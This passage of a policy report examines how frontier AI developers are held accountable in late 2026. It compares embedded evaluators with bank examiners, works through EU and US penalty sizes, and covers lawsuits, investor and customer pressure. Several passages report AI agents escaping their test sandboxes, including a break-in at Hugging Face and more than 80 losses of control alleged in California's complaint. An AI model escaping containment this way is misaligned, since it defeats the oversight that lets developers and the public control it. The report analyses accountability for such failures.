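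OpenAI's November agreements covered evaluators' conversations with employees but kept the company in control. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent errors, since employees can be wrong about what happened in another team, but a worried employee's account may reach the public only if the employer agrees with it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

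### How similar are embedded evaluators to bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. They do have desks in common, but not much authority:

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A legal right to records and staff | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models and tests, by agreement |
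| Who chooses the watcher | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Mostly the banks, through compulsory fees | Donors | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | Findings mostly secret; formal orders often public | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions, for released models only |
| Power to sanction | Can restrict the bank's business | None | None |

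Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, sees a fundamental difference in power between bank examiners and AI evaluators. Examiners can make a bank stop an activity, limit its growth or change its managers, she says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report on a CNBC story. If an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, she thinks they resemble an internal compliance department, which the company could set up on its own. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto but says they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it decides to release a model.

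The closely watched American banks that had steadier earnings answered to supervisors with these legal powers, so they are weak evidence of what METR can achieve. METR's donor funding does give it an advantage over Gujarat's auditors before the reform, who depended on fees from the plants they audited. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

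METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay on as an evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke at will, and that it is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Such ties can make an evaluator reluctant to offend, but METR still published its criticism in November.

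Closeness between supervisors and the firms they oversee is a problem in banking too. Hill notes that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and that critics often accused them afterward of being too friendly with the banks. Supervisors' powers can also shrink, as when US regulators recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

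METR is freer than a bank examiner to tell the public what it thinks. Examiners' ratings and most of their criticism are confidential by law, so depositors usually can't react to them. But Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners. METR would probably make such a request public.

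## What can an AI developer lose by ignoring its overseers?

An AI developer can legally ignore METR's advice, but ignoring the European Commission can lead to a fine. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

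The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine a developer for withholding documents, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or disregarding a request to restrict or withdraw the model.

American penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). New York's RAISE Act will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). California lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

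A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. OpenAI was earning revenue at that rate at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | 31.5 minutes |
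| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |

A state could allege many violations at once, but it would need 1,500 of them under SB 53 to match the EU's maximum.

### Is a $1.5 billion fine enough?

If the developer thinks it has a 25% chance of paying the full EU fine, the expected cost is 0.25 × $1.5 billion = $375 million, or under three days' revenue. By Becker's rule, the fine then deters only misconduct that would earn the developer less than $375 million. If releasing a model a month early would bring in an extra $1 billion, the fine would deter the developer only when it thought its chance of paying was more than two-thirds.

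The expected fine is probably lower than the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The cap is also based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a growing company's current revenue. In August, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) passed $40 billion, roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). If a company's revenue grows from $20 billion last year to $50 billion this year, the Commission can fine it at most $600 million, or about four days of its current revenue.

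The size of a revenue-based fine also depends on accounting. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through cloud companies, while Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion by Anthropic's method. If the Commission accepted that figure, a 3% fine would be $2.1 billion.

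Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), so a fine in 2027 could reach $1 billion or more. The law firm Freshfields reads the 3% as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, Google's maximum fine would be more than $10 billion, because its parent company takes in more than $350 billion a year.

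Companies sometimes react to penalties of this size. In the bread cases, class-action settlements averaged nearly 3% of annual sales, about the same as the EU's maximum penalty, and bakers in neighboring cities cut their markups. But an AI developer that delays a model may permanently lose customers to a rival, whereas a baker that stops fixing prices keeps most of its customers.

### Removal from the market

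The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in Europe, and that a ban would cost it all of its European sales:

| Sanction | Revenue lost | Chance | Expected cost | Days of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | 25% | $375 million | 2.7 |
| Six-month EU ban | $5 billion | 25% | $1.25 billion | 9.1 |
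| Six-month EU ban | $5 billion | 5% | $250 million | 1.8 |
| Two-year EU ban | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion | 36.5 |

The threat of a six-month ban is a stronger deterrent than the 25% chance of a maximum fine if the company thinks the ban is more than 7.5% likely. The loss from a ban could be larger than the table shows, because customers who switch during the ban may not return. It could also be smaller, because the company saves the cost of serving those customers and, if the ban covers only its newest model, can keep selling the previous one.

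The European Commission has a reason to hesitate before banning a model, because European businesses that rely on it would complain. But developers can't dismiss the possibility, because governments have already taken models offline. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States did so with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Suing over a promise

A developer can also get into legal trouble over a voluntary promise. If it tells the public that it constantly monitors its tests but doesn't, the statement is deceptive even if no AI law required the monitoring.

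California is using this argument against OpenAI in a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

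The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The older laws may therefore cover conduct that SB 53 doesn't. The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, because a public nuisance is something that harms the community at large, such as a polluted river.

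California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants. OpenAI takes in that much in a little over two days. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than a penalty of that size.

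No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. The suit came three months after OpenAI tightened its testing, so it can't explain those changes. An earlier letter might have contributed to them. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and several colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and three days later the company said it had begun isolating tests of Astra. But OpenAI had begun stopping the risky tests in July, before the letter.

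The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Deception cases deter companies from giving false reassurance better than they encourage openness, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to tell investigators less and to make fewer public promises that a prosecutor could quote.

Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Naming Altman changes the calculation above, because a fine the company could earn back in a few days may still worry an executive who might have to pay part of it.

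### Investors, government buyers and state prosecutors

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under US securities law, buyers can recover losses if the registration statement contained a materially false claim, without proving that the company lied on purpose.

Suppose someone discovered a false statement about safety in that document and the shares fell to $73. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share on about 980 million shares, or $9.8 billion, which is more than six times the maximum EU fine in the example. Anthropic would owe less if it proved that part of the fall had other causes, and it would owe nothing as long as the shares stayed above $83.

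Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes to investors the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", which is probably too vague to be false. A specific claim, such as one that every test is monitored live, would carry more risk. The filing also contains about 94 pages of warnings. Securities law penalizes hiding a danger, so a company can comply by disclosing the danger without reducing it. Investors don't appear to have sued a frontier developer over a broken safety promise so far. OpenAI doesn't expect to sell shares to the public until 2027.

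A government that buys AI services can write a safety promise into the contract, then withhold payment or end the contract if the company breaks that promise. Under the federal False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss. But in the best-known case of a government using its purchasing power against an AI developer, it punished the company for refusing to drop restrictions.

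Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel let the designation stand in September, and Anthropic has asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case. Government contracts give officials real influence over developers, which they can use to weaken developers' restraint as well as to strengthen it.

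SB 53 provides the most direct way to enforce a large developer's promises, because it penalizes the developer for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against deception and sabotage. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

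Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could do no more than complain. Its accusation led to no public case under the law. Vague wording in a company's framework helps the company, because a prosecutor has to prove what the framework required before proving that the company broke it.

### Losses that no statute sets

A developer's largest customers can hurt it more than most regulators can. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's top five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $1.7 billion per customer, more than the maximum EU fine in the worked example. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

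But customers seem not to have punished either company for the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, and its revenue from July to September was $16.9 billion, more than in the first half of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from just over $40 billion in August to about $50 billion by early October. It then stayed flat through November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, but competition could easily explain that. Both companies might have grown faster without the incidents. Even so, fear of losing customers seems to be a weak restraint on internal testing, which most customers never see.

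Losing staff may matter more, because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. This pressure is strongest at companies that recruited people with promises about safety, though there is little public evidence of how much it has changed their decisions.

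Insurers can make precautions a condition of coverage, but only for risks they are willing to cover. Anthropic warns in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, one worth $2 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm would bear at most a fifth of the cost. Even if it were certain to be held liable, it would have too little reason to be careful.

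A serious accident could also bring a much harsher law, which would hurt careful and careless developers alike. Anthropic sees a political risk in caution as well. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing mentions possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. If officials might punish a company for being too careful, restraint no longer reliably lowers its risk of regulation.

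### How AI developers differ from banks and power plants

| | Banks | Coal power plants | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Thousands in the United States | Hundreds in the United States | About a dozen |
| Visibility | Supervisors can inspect internal records | Sensors record some gases continuously | Outsiders see mainly what companies disclose |
| Product life | Loans often last years | Plants last decades | New models arrive within months |
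| Foreign rivals | Need permission to take local deposits | Few, since power rarely travels far | Can sell online almost anywhere |

There are so few frontier AI developers that an agency could watch each one closely. But each is harder to shut down because many businesses depend on it. The owner of one coal plant among hundreds could believe that the EPA would make an example of it, whereas a leading AI developer may expect the government to hesitate to shut it down.

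Developers are less likely to be punished for conduct they hide. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, and the public knew about only a few of those cases. If authorities discovered 10% of serious violations and penalized half of those, the chance of a penalty would be 5%, and the expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine would fall to $75 million, about half a day's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed escapes by late July, according to KQED. The others may have had none or kept them quiet.

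Investigations are slow compared with model releases. SEC investigations take about three years on average. One of that length that opened when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have ended in spring 2026, when recalling GPT-4 would have cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, a power plant that the EPA sued in 1999 was still worth cleaning up years later. AI regulators would therefore do better to target lasting practices, such as how a company contains its agents, than individual models.

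Foreign competition gives AI developers more to lose by holding back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow development on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't automate AI research. Banks also compete internationally, but a foreign bank can't enter a country's market just by putting a program online, as an AI developer can.

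### How much flexibility should developers have?

Developers have a good argument against detailed rules. A test written into law this year may be useless for next year's models, but companies would still have to spend engineers' time on it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Companies also have a reason to write less ambitious frameworks if they face heavy penalties for breaking them.

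But a law can let companies choose their methods and still punish them for ignoring those methods, as SB 53 already does. The changes that weakened the bill did much more than give companies technical flexibility. According to the Assembly's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty by 90%, limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries to the state.

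None of those changes was necessary to keep the law up to date. The narrower reporting duty also helps explain why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in under a law less than a year old. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still calls it strong but says it will need more work as AI advances. The industry's argument is strongest against fixed technical tests, but it doesn't justify a penalty so small that a company can earn it back in 10.5 minutes.
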